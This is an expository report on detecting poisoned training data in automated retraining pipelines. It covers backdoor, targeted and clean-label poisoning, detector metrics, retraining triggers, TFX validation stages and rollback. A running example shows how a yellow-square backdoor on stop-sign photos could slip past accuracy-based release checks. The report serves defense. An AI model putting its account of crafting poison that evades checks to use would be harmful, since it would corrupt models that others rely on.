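# Automated retraining pipelines and the detection of poisoned training data

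## Training data, poisoning and what a detector must do

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to change how a machine-learning model behaves. Systems that retrain repeatedly on new data are especially vulnerable. Many organisations run a retraining pipeline, which automatically takes in data, checks it, trains a model, tests it and releases it, often without anyone looking at the data. New data arrives in batches, such as one day's uploads, and anyone who can add to a batch has a chance to influence the next model. Poisoning detection is the attempt to find poisoned data before it does harm.

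Attackers have tried this on real systems. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe three cases in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to poison the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspected malware, someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family so that the service would misclassify it. All three attacks came after the model's first release and relied on it continuing to update. Vassilev and colleagues also caution that poisoning is difficult in practice because it requires some control over training. These few incidents are limited evidence of how common it is.

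### How samples shape a model

A sample is one item of training data, such as a table row, a document, or an image with its label. The label is the answer the model should learn to give, such as "stop" for a photograph of a stop sign. A computer stores the photograph as a long list of numbers that give the brightness of its pixels. A neural network turns that list into a probability for each possible label, and the label with the highest probability is the model's answer.

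Between its input and output, the network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants called biases and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. A sample's representation is the vector of numbers that an inner layer computes for it. In a trained network, pictures of the same kind of thing tend to have similar representations, so many detectors work on representations instead of pixels.

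Training means finding good values for all the weights and biases, written together as θ. A loss function L measures how far the network's output F(xᵢ; θ) for sample i is from the label yᵢ, and the training algorithm looks for the values that make the total as small as possible:

θ* = arg min over θ of Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Every sample contributes one term to this sum, and the formula does not depend on where the sample came from. In practice the algorithm takes many small steps, each computed from a few randomly chosen samples. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) that the samples the model currently gets wrong affect those steps most. A stranger who supplies samples can therefore change the model's weights without touching its code.

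### A patch on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a classifier of US traffic signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it carried a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. On images without the sticker, accuracy dropped by less than 1%. Their attacker was a contractor who trained the model and could change anything about the process. A retraining pipeline faces a weaker attacker, so the running example is a weaker version of this experiment.

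Suppose a company retrains its sign classifier every night on photographs that drivers upload with labels. An attacker uploads photographs of stop signs that carry a small yellow square, all labelled "speed limit". Because the signs' shape, colour and lettering normally go with the label "stop", the training algorithm can lower the loss by associating the square with "speed limit". The next model still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, but reads a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. The square is the backdoor trigger, the pattern in an input that makes a backdoored model do what the attacker chose.

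### What attackers aim at

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning by its aim. Indiscriminate poisoning, which other surveys call untargeted poisoning or an availability attack, lowers overall accuracy. The attacker might upload thousands of wrongly labelled signs until the classifier is useless. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one chosen input, such as a single photograph of a stop sign, and the attacker doesn't need to alter that photograph. Backdoor poisoning works on any input that contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. It requires an extra step, because the trigger has to be in the training data and again in the input when the model is in use.

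The attacker's aim largely determines whether ordinary monitoring is enough. Vassilev and colleagues note that indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in standard accuracy figures. It is also hard to carry out against a large neural network, which can memorise outliers and still perform well on clean data. Some published attacks of this kind assume that the attacker controls almost the whole training set, and Cinà and colleagues remark that success is then not very surprising. Accuracy figures are almost useless for detecting targeted and backdoor attacks, because a targeted attack changes the answer to only one input, and the test images for a backdoored model do not contain the yellow square that triggers the backdoor. Detecting these attacks requires examining the training data.

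### How attackers make poison

The simplest way to poison training data is label flipping, in which the attacker gives a sample a wrong label without changing its content. In the running example, the attacker instead adds new samples with altered pictures and wrong labels. Both methods leave a visible contradiction between picture and label, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) says that label checks can expose such contradictions.

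A clean-label poison has a correct label. This is the realistic case when the attacker supplies the content and someone else assigns the labels, as when antivirus signatures classify malware files. Clean-label poisons are harder to make. Tsipras and colleagues first put the patch only on images that already belonged to the attacker's chosen class, which mostly failed. Even at 25% poisoning, only one class passed 50% attack success. A model that can recognise an image from its content learns to rely little on the patch. So they made the images harder for a model to recognise, either by blending them towards another class with an image generator or by adding small distortions computed to confuse a separate classifier. People still saw correctly labelled images, but the patch now helped the model classify them during training.

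Clean-label methods also exist for targeted attacks. In a feature collision, the attacker slightly alters pictures of speed-limit signs until their representations lie close to that of the chosen stop sign, so that the model learns to classify the stop sign as a speed-limit sign. This requires the representations to stay fixed during training, and Cinà and colleagues report that the attack fails completely when training also updates the layers that compute them, while newer methods, which match the effect of the poison on the training steps, work on models trained from scratch. A pipeline that retrains only the model's last layers each night is therefore vulnerable to feature collisions, which full retraining would defeat.

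Attackers have also used various backdoor triggers, including a patch in one place, faint patterns blended across the whole image, slight warping of the picture, and real objects such as sunglasses in a face-recognition system. A detector built to find one repeated square is poorly suited to finding most of these. Human inspection is a weak fallback for clean-label poison. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test with 48 professional annotators and 16 attacks in which the annotators missed over 86% of the poison that altered content but not labels.

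### What the attacker controls and knows

The usual assumption for a retraining pipeline is that the attacker is a malicious data provider. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) states the common form of this assumption, in which the attacker can poison a small portion of the training data but has no access to the training process. Whether the attacker also controls labels depends on the pipeline. The poison rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned, and the poison count is their absolute number. The section on web-scale data covers how many documents it takes to poison a language model.

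Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary more. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings, and in the strictest version also knows which detector is in place. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing. Most practical attacks fall in between. The attacker collects similar data, trains a substitute model, designs the poison against it and hopes the poison also works on the real model. Tsipras and colleagues argue that generous assumptions are reasonable because most pipelines use the same standard architectures and public datasets exist for most kinds of input. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) reports, somewhat reassuringly, that attacks designed from the training data alone were weak and often failed against deep networks. That result concerns attacks on general accuracy, however, and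 the yellow square attack requires no knowledge of the network.

Cinà and colleagues question a different assumption, that the attacker knows exactly what input the model will receive. Many targeted attacks are optimised against the same image the researchers then use to test them, and few backdoor experiments let lighting or camera angle alter the pattern. A real attacker cannot know in advance exactly which pixels a car's camera will record on a wet evening, so published success rates may overstate what an attacker could do on a road. The defender in these experiments also lacks information, seeing only the mixed data and not knowing how many samples are poisoned, by which method, or with what target.

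### Why poison is not just bad data

Every large dataset contains mistakes. Drivers pick the wrong label, lenses get dirty, and a faulty app uploads the same photograph forty times. Tsipras and colleagues observe that such samples tend to degrade a model only slightly. More importantly, nobody chose them to get past a check, so a rule that catches most duplicates this month will probably catch most of them next month. Poisoning is less predictable because attackers can adapt to the rules. An attacker who learns that the pipeline rejects images above a certain brightness, for example, will upload darker ones.

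The main argument for detection is that this freedom has a limit. Cinà and colleagues reason that poisoned samples have to differ from the rest of the training data, or they would have no effect on training, and that a detector can look for this difference. The argument is sound, but the difference need not be in the quantity a given detector measures. Vassilev and colleagues cite a case in which two well-known detectors that look for unusual representations were ineffective against clean-label poison in malware classifiers.

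Not every unusual sample is poison. The Alan Turing Institute's short guide *Data Poisoning Detection* warns that legitimate outliers are hard to tell from poison and that removing them makes the training data less diverse. For example, a driver might upload a picture of a stop sign on which a passer-by had left a yellow sticker, with the correct label "stop". A crude filter would remove it along with the attacker's pictures, even though it is the only sample in the batch that counteracts the backdoor by pairing the sticker with the correct label.

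Drift, a change over time in the data or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, further complicates detection and is a main reason to retrain. Vassilev and colleagues describe industrial plants whose operators retrain attack detectors as the plant's signals drift. An intruder can imitate the readings of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that a later attack looks like normal operation.

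### Measuring a detector

A detector scores samples or batches by how suspicious they are. It becomes a filter when the pipeline removes what it flags. Recall is the share of the poison that the detector flags, the false positive rate is the share of the clean data that it flags, and precision is the share of the flagged data that is poison. The table applies a detector with the same recall and false positive rate to two invented training sets of 50,000 images each.

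| | 500 poisoned images | 100 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Poisoned images flagged | 480 | 96 |
| Clean images flagged | 480 | 484 |
| Recall | 96% | 96% |
| False positive rate | 0.97% | 0.97% |
| Precision | 50% | 17% |

Precision falls sharply when less of the data is poisoned, even though the detector is no worse. A person reviewing the flagged images in the second set sees about five clean images for every poisoned one. The figures in the left-hand column are realistic. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Han and colleagues detected at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks without a backdoor trigger, and discarded less than 2% of the training data.

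High recall means little by itself, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. Lin and colleagues ran an existing detector, SCALE-UP, on a handwritten-digit training set whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest. It flagged all the poisoned samples, but also 84.3% of the clean ones.

None of these figures shows whether the attack still works. For that, researchers train a model on what remains and compute the attack success rate. For a backdoor, Tsipras and colleagues define it as a probability over fresh test samples x with true label y:

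attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

Here T adds the backdoor trigger to the input, f is the trained model and t is the label that the attacker wants. In the running example, t is "speed limit", and the rate is the share of all other signs that the model classifies as speed limits once they carry the yellow square. A targeted attack has only one input, so researchers repeat the whole attack many times and count successes. Recall doesn't show whether the 20 images that the detector in the left-hand column misses are enough to plant a backdoor. Han and colleagues set three requirements for a cleaned dataset: the attack fails, accuracy stays close to that of a model trained on clean data, and the filter discards few samples. These requirements conflict, and later comparisons of detectors measure the trade-off.

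All the measures except the number of samples flagged require knowing which samples are poisoned. Researchers know this because they inserted the poison themselves, but the operator of a live pipeline knows it at most for a small verified set of samples that people have inspected individually and marked clean or poisoned.

### What "before a model is built" means

Papers often describe their detectors as finding poison before training, which is misleading because many detectors start by training a model. Some do work on the data alone, for instance by counting labels or looking for duplicate images. Lin and colleagues call their method a prior-training defence, but they first train a model briefly on the suspect dataset so that it learns the backdoor. They then add random noise to each sample and measure how much the model's probabilities shift, which is less for poisoned samples than for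 clean ones.

A model of this sort is a helper model, used only to inspect the data and never released, so it can safely learn from poisoned examples. A helper model may also be trained on other data, as in the work of Han and colleagues, who used a separate image collection. In both cases, "before" means before the released model exists. In a nightly pipeline, a helper model that needs training on each new batch adds a second training run to the schedule.

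Detection can also happen after training, by checking the model's weights for signs of a backdoor or by screening the photographs it receives in use for a trigger such as a yellow square. Both methods belong to a separate literature and are outside the scope of this report. They also don't fully protect a retraining pipeline, because finding a backdoor in last night's model does not reveal which photographs put it there, and if those stay in the store, tonight's model will learn from them again.

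## What starts a retraining run

A retraining trigger is the event or measurement that starts a retraining run. The sign company's runs start on a nightly schedule, but a run can also start when enough new data arrives or accuracy falls. The trigger determines how soon a poisoned batch can reach a model, and therefore how long a detector has to examine the batch first.

The time between retraining runs can be short. Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, analysed four months of records from 3,000 pipelines at Google, which had trained over 450,000 models. On average a pipeline updated its models 7 times a day, and 1.12% of pipelines did so more than 100 times a day. A few busy pipelines raised the average; most trained about one model a day, but some trained close to a thousand. The pipelines released only a fifth to a quarter of the models they trained.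 Consecutive runs shared about two-thirds of their batches, partly because many pipelines train on a rolling window of recent data. A poisoned batch can therefore enter several models before it leaves the window. These figures are dated and come from one company, but seven runs a day leaves less than three and a half hours between runs, too little time for people to review a large batch.

### Schedules and data counts

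Retraining on a schedule requires only a clock, and it responds to a change within one interval plus the training time. Its usual fault is bad timing. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) points out that calendar retraining can come too early, which wastes computing and validation work and disrupts users, or too late, which lets outdated predictions accumulate. A schedule can also call for runs faster than the pipeline can finish them. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) simulated a pipeline that was due to retrain every 500 samples but took 520 samples' worth of time to train and release a model. Because runs could not overlap, the pipeline skipped every second one. A nightly run that takes 25 hours would likewise start only every second night.

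The pipeline can instead start retraining after a set number of new samples. *Continuous Training in ML*, an undated guide from the makers of the model-management tool MLflow, gives the example of retraining after 10,000 new labelled records. The time between runs then depends on how fast data arrives, and the model may go stale when little comes in. Because the pipeline counts samples regardless of their content, a faulty app that uploads the same photograph thousands of times makes the next run start sooner, and an attacker with enough uploads can do the same.

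### A fall in accuracy

To measure a deployed model's accuracy, a pipeline needs the correct labels for recent inputs. Park and Paul (2021), in *Continuous Adaptation for Machine Learning System to Data Changes*, built a small example with Google's pipeline software. Once enough new images arrive, the current model classifies them. If its accuracy is below 0.9, the pipeline adds the images to the training set and trains a new model. Park and Paul assumed that correct labels were already available, but note that in practice experts would have to supply them first. Because the images that lowered the accuracy are added to the training set with their labels, an attacker who supplied wrong labels could trigger a retraining run that uses them.

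The pipeline reacts only after enough errors have accumulated. A shorter measuring window reduces this delay but makes false alarms more likely. Dasari's simulated pipeline retrained when the error rate over the last 200 samples exceeded 27%, although the normal rate was about 24%. An error rate measured on 200 samples has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so chance alone would often push it past that threshold. When the pipeline was fast, false alarms used up every permitted retraining run before the data had changed.

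ADWIN, a widely used drift detector, triggers retraining less readily. It keeps a window of recent errors and signals a change when the average error in the newer part differs from that in the older part by more than chance would plausibly explain. Slow changes rarely produce such a difference, and with gradual drift ADWIN used only 30% of the permitted runs.

Dasari compared these retraining triggers on artificial streams of 10,000 samples in which drift began halfway through. Each pipeline could retrain 5, 10 or 20 times. The table gives accuracy after the drift began, for a model that did not change between retraining runs.

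| What started retraining | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error above a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule did clearly better under sudden and gradual drift. Under recurring drift, where the data switched back and forth every 1,000 samples, it did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The tight limit on runs probably explains much of the result, since each false alarm used up a run needed later. Dasari also used a simple linear model and assumed that correct labels arrived immediately.

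In a second set of tests, the model also updated after every sample, and the choice of retraining trigger then made no practical difference. But with such updates a detector has no batch to examine, because each sample changes the released model as soon as it arrives.

### Code changes and human requests

MLflow recommends reviewing whether to retrain after any change to the code or the schema (the list of fields in the data and their types). A new encoding for one field can make a model invalid while its accuracy figures still look normal. This trigger needs a record of versions and reacts as soon as someone registers a change. It also reacts to harmless changes, such as a renamed field, and misses changes of meaning that leave the schema intact, such as an app update that starts recording brightness on a different scale. At Google, the training code had changed between consecutive runs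 in only about 15% of cases, so most runs had another cause.

People also start runs by hand, for example after they change the training code or correct the data. Someone has to notice a reason to retrain, which may take weeks, and they can mistake a chance dip in accuracy for a real decline. They can also start a run without anyone having looked at the new samples.

### Measuring drift in the data

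Drift measures need no labels. They compare the inputs in a new batch with older reference data, such as the data behind the current model, and can do so as soon as the batch arrives. Suppose the sign company sorts photographs by brightness into three bins, dark, medium and bright. The shares of the bins used to be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and in the new batch they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The population stability index (PSI) compares the old share oᵢ of each bin i with its new share nᵢ:

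PSI = Σᵢ (nᵢ − oᵢ) ln(nᵢ / oᵢ)

For the photographs, this gives:

(0.4 − 0.5) ln(0.4 / 0.5) + (0.3 − 0.3) ln(0.3 / 0.3) + (0.3 − 0.2) ln(0.3 / 0.2) ≈ 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 = 0.063

No term can be negative, so a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another. MLflow describes 0.2 as a widely used alert threshold, and the pipeline would not retrain at that threshold.

The index becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one dataset but not in the other. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both sets of shares with their average, mᵢ = (oᵢ + nᵢ) / 2:

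JSD = ½ Σᵢ oᵢ ln(oᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ nᵢ ln(nᵢ / mᵢ)

It is 0 for identical shares and can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69. For the photographs it is about 0.008.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance needs no bins. For each possible value x, F(x) is the share of samples with a value of x or less, and the distance is the largest gap between the old and new shares:

D = maxₓ |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

F(x) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4 at the upper edge of the dark bin and from 0.8 to 0.7 at the upper edge of the medium bin, a gap of 0.1 at each. The exact brightness values could show a larger gap somewhere inside a bin. A statistical test gives the probability of a distance at least this large if both datasets came from the same source.

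All three measures work better on tables than on images, because individual pixels mean little on their own. *Modyn* (2023), a research system for running retraining pipelines, therefore uses the most recent model to compute a representation of each image or text and measures drift in those representations. Its documentation describes drift detection on images as an open research area.

Small amounts of poison barely affect such totals. If an attacker's photographs make up 1% of a batch and all of them are bright, the bright share rises from 0.2 to 0.208, and the other two shares fall from 0.5 to 0.495 and from 0.3 to 0.297. The index is then about 0.0004, roughly 1/500 of the alert threshold.

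### Drift without a loss of accuracy

In covariate drift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and correct outputs stays the same. For example, photographs of road signs are brighter in summer, but a stop sign still means stop, and a model that already classifies bright photographs well loses no accuracy. In concept drift, the relation itself changes, as when a road authority gives an existing sign a new meaning. The photographs may look the same as before, so a measure computed only on inputs would not detect the change.

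Dasari found a clear case of harmless drift in a public dataset of 590,000 card transactions, some of them fraudulent. Between the first and second halves, 190 of 428 features had shifted according to Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests at p < 0.001. Chance would produce fewer than one such result among 428 tests, so the drift was real, yet accuracy did not consistently fall. The size of the dataset may partly explain this. With about 295,000 transactions in each half, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of about 0.005 is significant at p < 0.001. A pipeline that retrains on every statistically significant shift will retrain constantly if its batches are large.

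Whether drift matters also depends on what users ask the model. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) describes an estate agency whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio apartments change, a model trained on the whole market is out of date, but retraining it would hardly improve the answers customers get.

### When true labels arrive late

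Drivers in the running example send unchecked labels with their photographs. In fraud detection, confirmation may come days after the payment. MLflow suggests waiting until enough labels have accumulated, then retraining on that older window of data. In the meantime, it suggests using pseudo-labels, which are the current model's own predictions treated as correct. These carry over the model's mistakes, including those caused by a backdoor it has already learned.

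*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that retrains only if a detector has found drift, at least 70% of the planned training window has labels, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there is drift but one of the other conditions fails, the pipeline keeps the current model and alerts a person. In the paper's standard settings, labels arrive 800 samples late and the training window holds 2,700 samples, so retraining can start no earlier than about 800 + 0.7 × 2,700 = 2,690 samples after the estimated start of the drift. Checks that use only the inputs run without this delay.

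The rule reduced needless retraining. On data streams where the start of drift was known, it retrained before drift began an eighth to a third as often as a pipeline that retrained whenever the detector signalled. But on most of those streams it had a lower overall score, which counts correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and reversals. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports a better outcome for a rule that learns from experience whether to retrain now or defer. When labels were delayed, it outperformed a fixed schedule that acted equally often, which suggests that the gain came from better timing.

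### Retraining as a question of cost

Detectors such as ADWIN take no account of what retraining costs. CARA, the method that Mahadevan and Mathioudakis propose, compares that cost with the cost of keeping a stale model. For one query q, meaning an input on which a user wants a prediction, it computes:

ψ(q, D, M) = (1 / |D|) Σ over (x, y) in D of sim(q, x) · ℓ(M, x, y)

D is a batch of labelled samples and M is the current model. The loss ℓ is 1 if the model misclassifies sample x and 0 otherwise, and sim(q, x) is larger the closer the sample is to the query, so errors on samples close to users' queries count most. CARA adds up the result over all current queries, once with the newest batch as D and once with the batch the model was trained on, and subtracts the second total from the first. The subtraction matters when users move on to harder queries while the data stays the same, because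 retraining would not help them.

The operator has to express the retraining cost in the same unit. If training takes 5 seconds and the operator would accept 150 misclassified queries to avoid it, the cost is 150. The main version of CARA retrains when staleness in the current batch exceeds a threshold chosen by testing different values on past data. Another version adds up staleness since the last run, and a third uses the best fixed interval.

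Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested the method on three real datasets against ADWIN and DDM, a detector that signals when the error rate rises too far. The table gives averages over a range of retraining costs for the main version. "Extra cost" is the excess over the cost of the best possible schedule, chosen with full knowledge of the future.

| Dataset and measure | CARA | ADWIN | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
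| Electricity prices: extra cost | 8% | 286% | 157% |
| Electricity prices: retraining runs | 2.4 | 20.0 | 11.6 |
| Electricity prices: accuracy | 68% | 72% | 73% |
| Flight delays: extra cost | 6% | 86% | 100% |
| Flight delays: retraining runs | 27.7 | 24.0 | 10.6 |
| Flight delays: accuracy | 60% | 62% | 60% |
| Forest cover: extra cost | 26% | 74% | 57% |
| Forest cover: retraining runs | 16.6 | 43.2 | 26.0 |
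| Forest cover: accuracy | 66% | 80% | 76% |

CARA had a much lower cost than the detectors on every dataset, but the comparison favours it because CARA minimises the cost being measured and the detectors have no access to it. The paper's abstract also claims better accuracy than the detectors. The paper reports this where the cost of retraining is low, but the averages don't support it as a general claim, and on forest cover CARA was 14 percentage points less accurate than ADWIN. The results do show that an operator who can assign a cost to retraining can avoid many runs, sometimes with a considerable loss of accuracy.

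Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, object that CARA assumes nearly stable data and a task whose difficulty stays constant. They forecast future accuracy instead. In simplified form, the total they try to minimise is:

cost = α × (number of retraining runs) + Σₜ (error rate of the model in use in period t)

Here α is the cost of one retraining run. At α = 0.9, a run costs as much as misclassifying 90% of one period's inputs. The method, UPF, fits a linear regression to the error rates of past models and uses it to predict a model's error from when it was trained, when it will be used, the gap between the two, and summary figures on drift. Each prediction is a probability distribution, so UPF can estimate a range of total costs for retraining now and another for keeping the current model. It compares the high ends of these ranges and retrains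 if the 95th percentile of cost is lower with retraining.

UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets (five real, two synthetic), and CARA was slightly better on flight delays. UPF's margin over the best alternative varied widely. Its cost was 3.05 against 3.74 on wildlife camera photographs, but 0.1293 against 0.1294 on a dataset of fake reviews.

On the electricity data, UPF retrained less often when the cost of retraining, α, was higher. At α = 0.1, it retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy, while a schedule with perfect foresight retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%. At α = 0.9, UPF almost never retrained. ADWIN, at its stricter setting, retrained once on average at both values of α. Regol and colleagues include data cleaning and the risk of releasing a new model in the cost of retraining, so an operator could also include inspecting each batch for poison. Neither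 method estimates the harm that a poisoned batch would do.

### Why the data changed

None of these retraining triggers shows why the data changed. Sadeghian and colleagues distinguish drift from data corruption, an upstream fault that alters the recorded inputs but not the relation the model should learn. Retraining suits many kinds of drift but is the wrong response to corruption, and a detector that monitors error rates can confuse the two. Poisoning is another possible cause. The brightness shares in the example could have changed because the days grew longer, because a new version of the app brightens every picture, or because an attacker supplied a fifth of the batch, mostly bright photographs. The index is 0.063 in each case, so a pipeline with a threshold of 0.05 would retrain in all three.

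## How a retraining run is checked, stopped and reversed

A retraining trigger starts a run without establishing why the data changed, so later checks have to keep a bad batch out of the released model. *The Pipeline for the Continuous Development of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Steidl, Felderer and Ramler, 2023) reviews 151 sources on retraining pipelines and sorts the pipelines' tasks into four stages: data handling, model learning, software development and system operations. TensorFlow Extended (TFX), the open-source software behind the Google pipelines in the previous section, has components for most of the checks in such a pipeline. The sign company could build its nightly run from these components.

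### One batch from intake to release

Suppose drivers upload 8,000 photographs on Tuesday. A component called ExampleGen imports them as a span, TFX's word for a batch, and rejects little except files it cannot read. According to TensorFlow's *The ExampleGen TFX Pipeline Component*, a span can have several versions. If someone removes blurred photographs, the remaining set becomes a new version, and later steps use the latest version by default. In many cases the import makes a full copy of the data, which helps explain why intake took about 22% of the computation in the pipelines that Xin and colleagues studied. The copy is a fixed snapshot that engineers can return to even if the original store changes. ExampleGen also splits the snapshot, for example into 6,000 photographs for training and 2,000 for evaluation.

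ExampleValidator then compares summary statistics of the batch with a schema. TensorFlow's *The ExampleValidator TFX Pipeline Component* also lists checks for drift and for differences between the training data and the inputs the released model receives. The component produces a report of anomalies, and the pipeline's author decides whether an anomaly stops the steps that follow, including training.

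After training, the Evaluator tests the new model and the last approved one on the evaluation photographs. If the new model meets the developer's criteria, the Evaluator marks it "blessed". The sample settings in TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* require the new model to be at least 50% accurate and no less accurate than the last approved model, both on the whole dataset and on each of several slices of it. The first model in a pipeline has no predecessor, so only the 50% minimum applies to it.

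InfraValidator checks that the model loads and, optionally, that it responds to sample requests. According to TensorFlow's *The InfraValidator TFX Pipeline Component*, the sample requests only test whether the model responds, so a wrong answer still passes. The last component, Pusher, releases the model based on approvals from earlier components. TensorFlow's *The Pusher TFX Pipeline Component* describes InfraValidator's approval as optional but recommended.

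An operator can start with a limited release, in which the new model serves a small share of users while the old one serves the rest. If drivers in the trial group report more misread signs, the company stops the release. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar arrangement at Meta, where requests go either to a main model or to one of many experimental ones. After full release, the remaining remedy is a rollback, which puts an earlier model back into service. On-call engineers at Meta investigate whether a released model is broken and needs to be rolled back.

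### Most trained models go unreleased

Google's pipelines released only about one retrained model in four, and services kept using the last released model in the meantime. This low release rate is poor evidence of how many bad batches the checks caught, because only about half of the pipelines had components for validating data and models. Xin and colleagues found no simple explanation for the rate. Changes in data and training code were similar for released and unreleased models. Xin and colleagues also thought it unlikely that limits on release frequency were responsible, because training took 168 hours on average and releases came about 40 hours apart. That argument is weak, since a pipeline that trains many models in parallel can finish them much more often than every 168 hours.

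When a run fails a late check, the computation already spent on it is wasted. Analysing and validating data and models took about 35% of the computation, more than training did. Xin and colleagues therefore built a classifier that predicts, before training begins, whether a run will end in a release. By skipping the runs predicted to fail, a pipeline could save half of the computation spent on unreleased models without losing any releases. The classifier offers no protection against a backdoor, because it learns from past releases and would treat a poisoned batch as promising if the resulting model would pass every check.

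### Why a good test result is not enough

The evaluation photographs come from the same batch as the training photographs, so whatever corrupted one set has probably corrupted the other. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a new release of the Facebook app in which the sound does not work, so the data wrongly shows many users muting their videos. A model retrained on this data passes its test because the held-out data contains the same error. When engineers repair the app, the model's performance falls again because it was trained on the faulty data.

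If the data has been deliberately poisoned, the backdoored model can even score higher on the test than the current one. Suppose 80 of Tuesday's 8,000 photographs show stop signs with a yellow square on them and are labelled "speed limit". A random split puts about 60 of them into training and 20 into evaluation. Suppose also that 60 are enough to plant the backdoor, and that the new model is slightly worse than the current one on clean photographs.

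| | Current model | New, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on 1,980 clean photographs | 1,881 (95.0%) | 1,871 (94.5%) |
| Matches the false label on 20 poisoned photographs | 0 | 20 |
| Measured accuracy | 94.05% | 94.55% |

The 20 altered stop signs in the test set are mislabeled, so the current model is marked wrong for reading them correctly and the backdoored model is marked right for misreading them. The backdoored model would therefore pass a release rule that accepts any model at least as accurate as the last one.

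A test set that the company collects and drivers cannot add to would remove this advantage. The new model would score half a percentage point lower on clean photographs, but with 2,000 test images the standard error of each accuracy figure is also about half a point. An operator who rejected every model over such a difference would reject many harmless ones. Slices would help only if one of them contained yellow squares. A limited release can also miss the backdoor, because the attacker can wait for the full release before putting stickers on real signs.

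Ordinary quality control is poorly suited to detecting backdoors. Under Meta's definition, described by Shankar and colleagues, a batch is corrupted if a model retrained on it performs worse. A batch that plants a backdoor without changing accuracy does not meet that definition.

### What to do after an alarm

When a data check raises an alarm about a batch, the operator has to decide whether to block the update, usually before knowing the cause. At Meta, for example, engineers often take longer to find and fix a bug than the pipeline takes to start its next run. Shankar and colleagues point out that blocking too often leaves outdated models in service, while blocking too rarely lets broken ones in.

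Discarding the whole batch is the simplest response, but it also discards the clean photographs. For a company that trains on the past 30 days, one missing day is about 3% of the data. A pipeline that trains only on the newest batch would have nothing left to train on. More data is lost if batches are blocked often. Shankar and colleagues examined about a month of data from each of two Instagram pipelines, and counted a day as a failure if performance fell beyond a set limit. Depending on the limit, 17% to 33% of days were failures on one pipeline and 44% to 59% on the other. Even a perfect detector would have blocked the pipelines on those days. An attacker could also exploit a strict rule by uploading obviously bad photographs every day, so that the pipeline kept discarding honest drivers' photographs too.

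Quarantine keeps the batch out of training but stores it for inspection, so the company can still use it if the alarm proves false. With a 30-day window, quarantine is probably the best default, since a missing day does little harm and the decision is reversible. Someone has to inspect the stored batches, though, or they pile up and the effect is the same as discarding them.

Dropping only the suspicious samples keeps most of the batch. This requires a detector that scores individual samples, and any poison it misses goes into training. The detector can also remove rare but legitimate samples, such as the correctly labelled stop sign with a yellow sticker. In TFX, the reduced batch becomes a new version of the span, and engineers can keep the old version for investigation.

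The pipeline can also train on the last snapshot that passed its checks, or keep the current model. Both options assume that the earlier data was clean and leave the model out of date. In Dasari's simulation of sudden drift, an extreme case, a model that was never retrained was about 21 percentage points less accurate than one retrained on a schedule.

The remaining option is to ask a person, which works only if alarms are rare enough for people to take them seriously. Meta once notified its engineers whenever the share of non-missing values in a feature fell by more than 30%. So many notifications were false alarms that the engineers silenced them and eventually abandoned the method. People may also need more than a warning to find the cause of a problem. In one case, a model with over 10,000 features had performed badly for several days, but engineers could not tell which features were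 broken because most had at least one unusual statistic.

### Tracing and undoing a poisoned run

A rollback requires knowing which models are affected. Suppose the sign company trains every night on the past 30 days of photographs, poison arrives on 10 June, and someone discovers it on the morning of 20 June. All ten models from the nights of 10 to 19 June have trained on it. The company can return to the model of 9 June, remove the poisoned photographs from the stored batch and train again. If it restored the old model without removing the photographs, that night's run would bring the backdoor back.

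Some pipelines warm-start, meaning they begin training from the previous model's weights. Such pipelines produced 9% of the models at Google. When a pipeline warm-starts, removing the poison from the data is not enough, because the starting weights may already contain the backdoor. The next run has to start from the weights of 9 June or from scratch.

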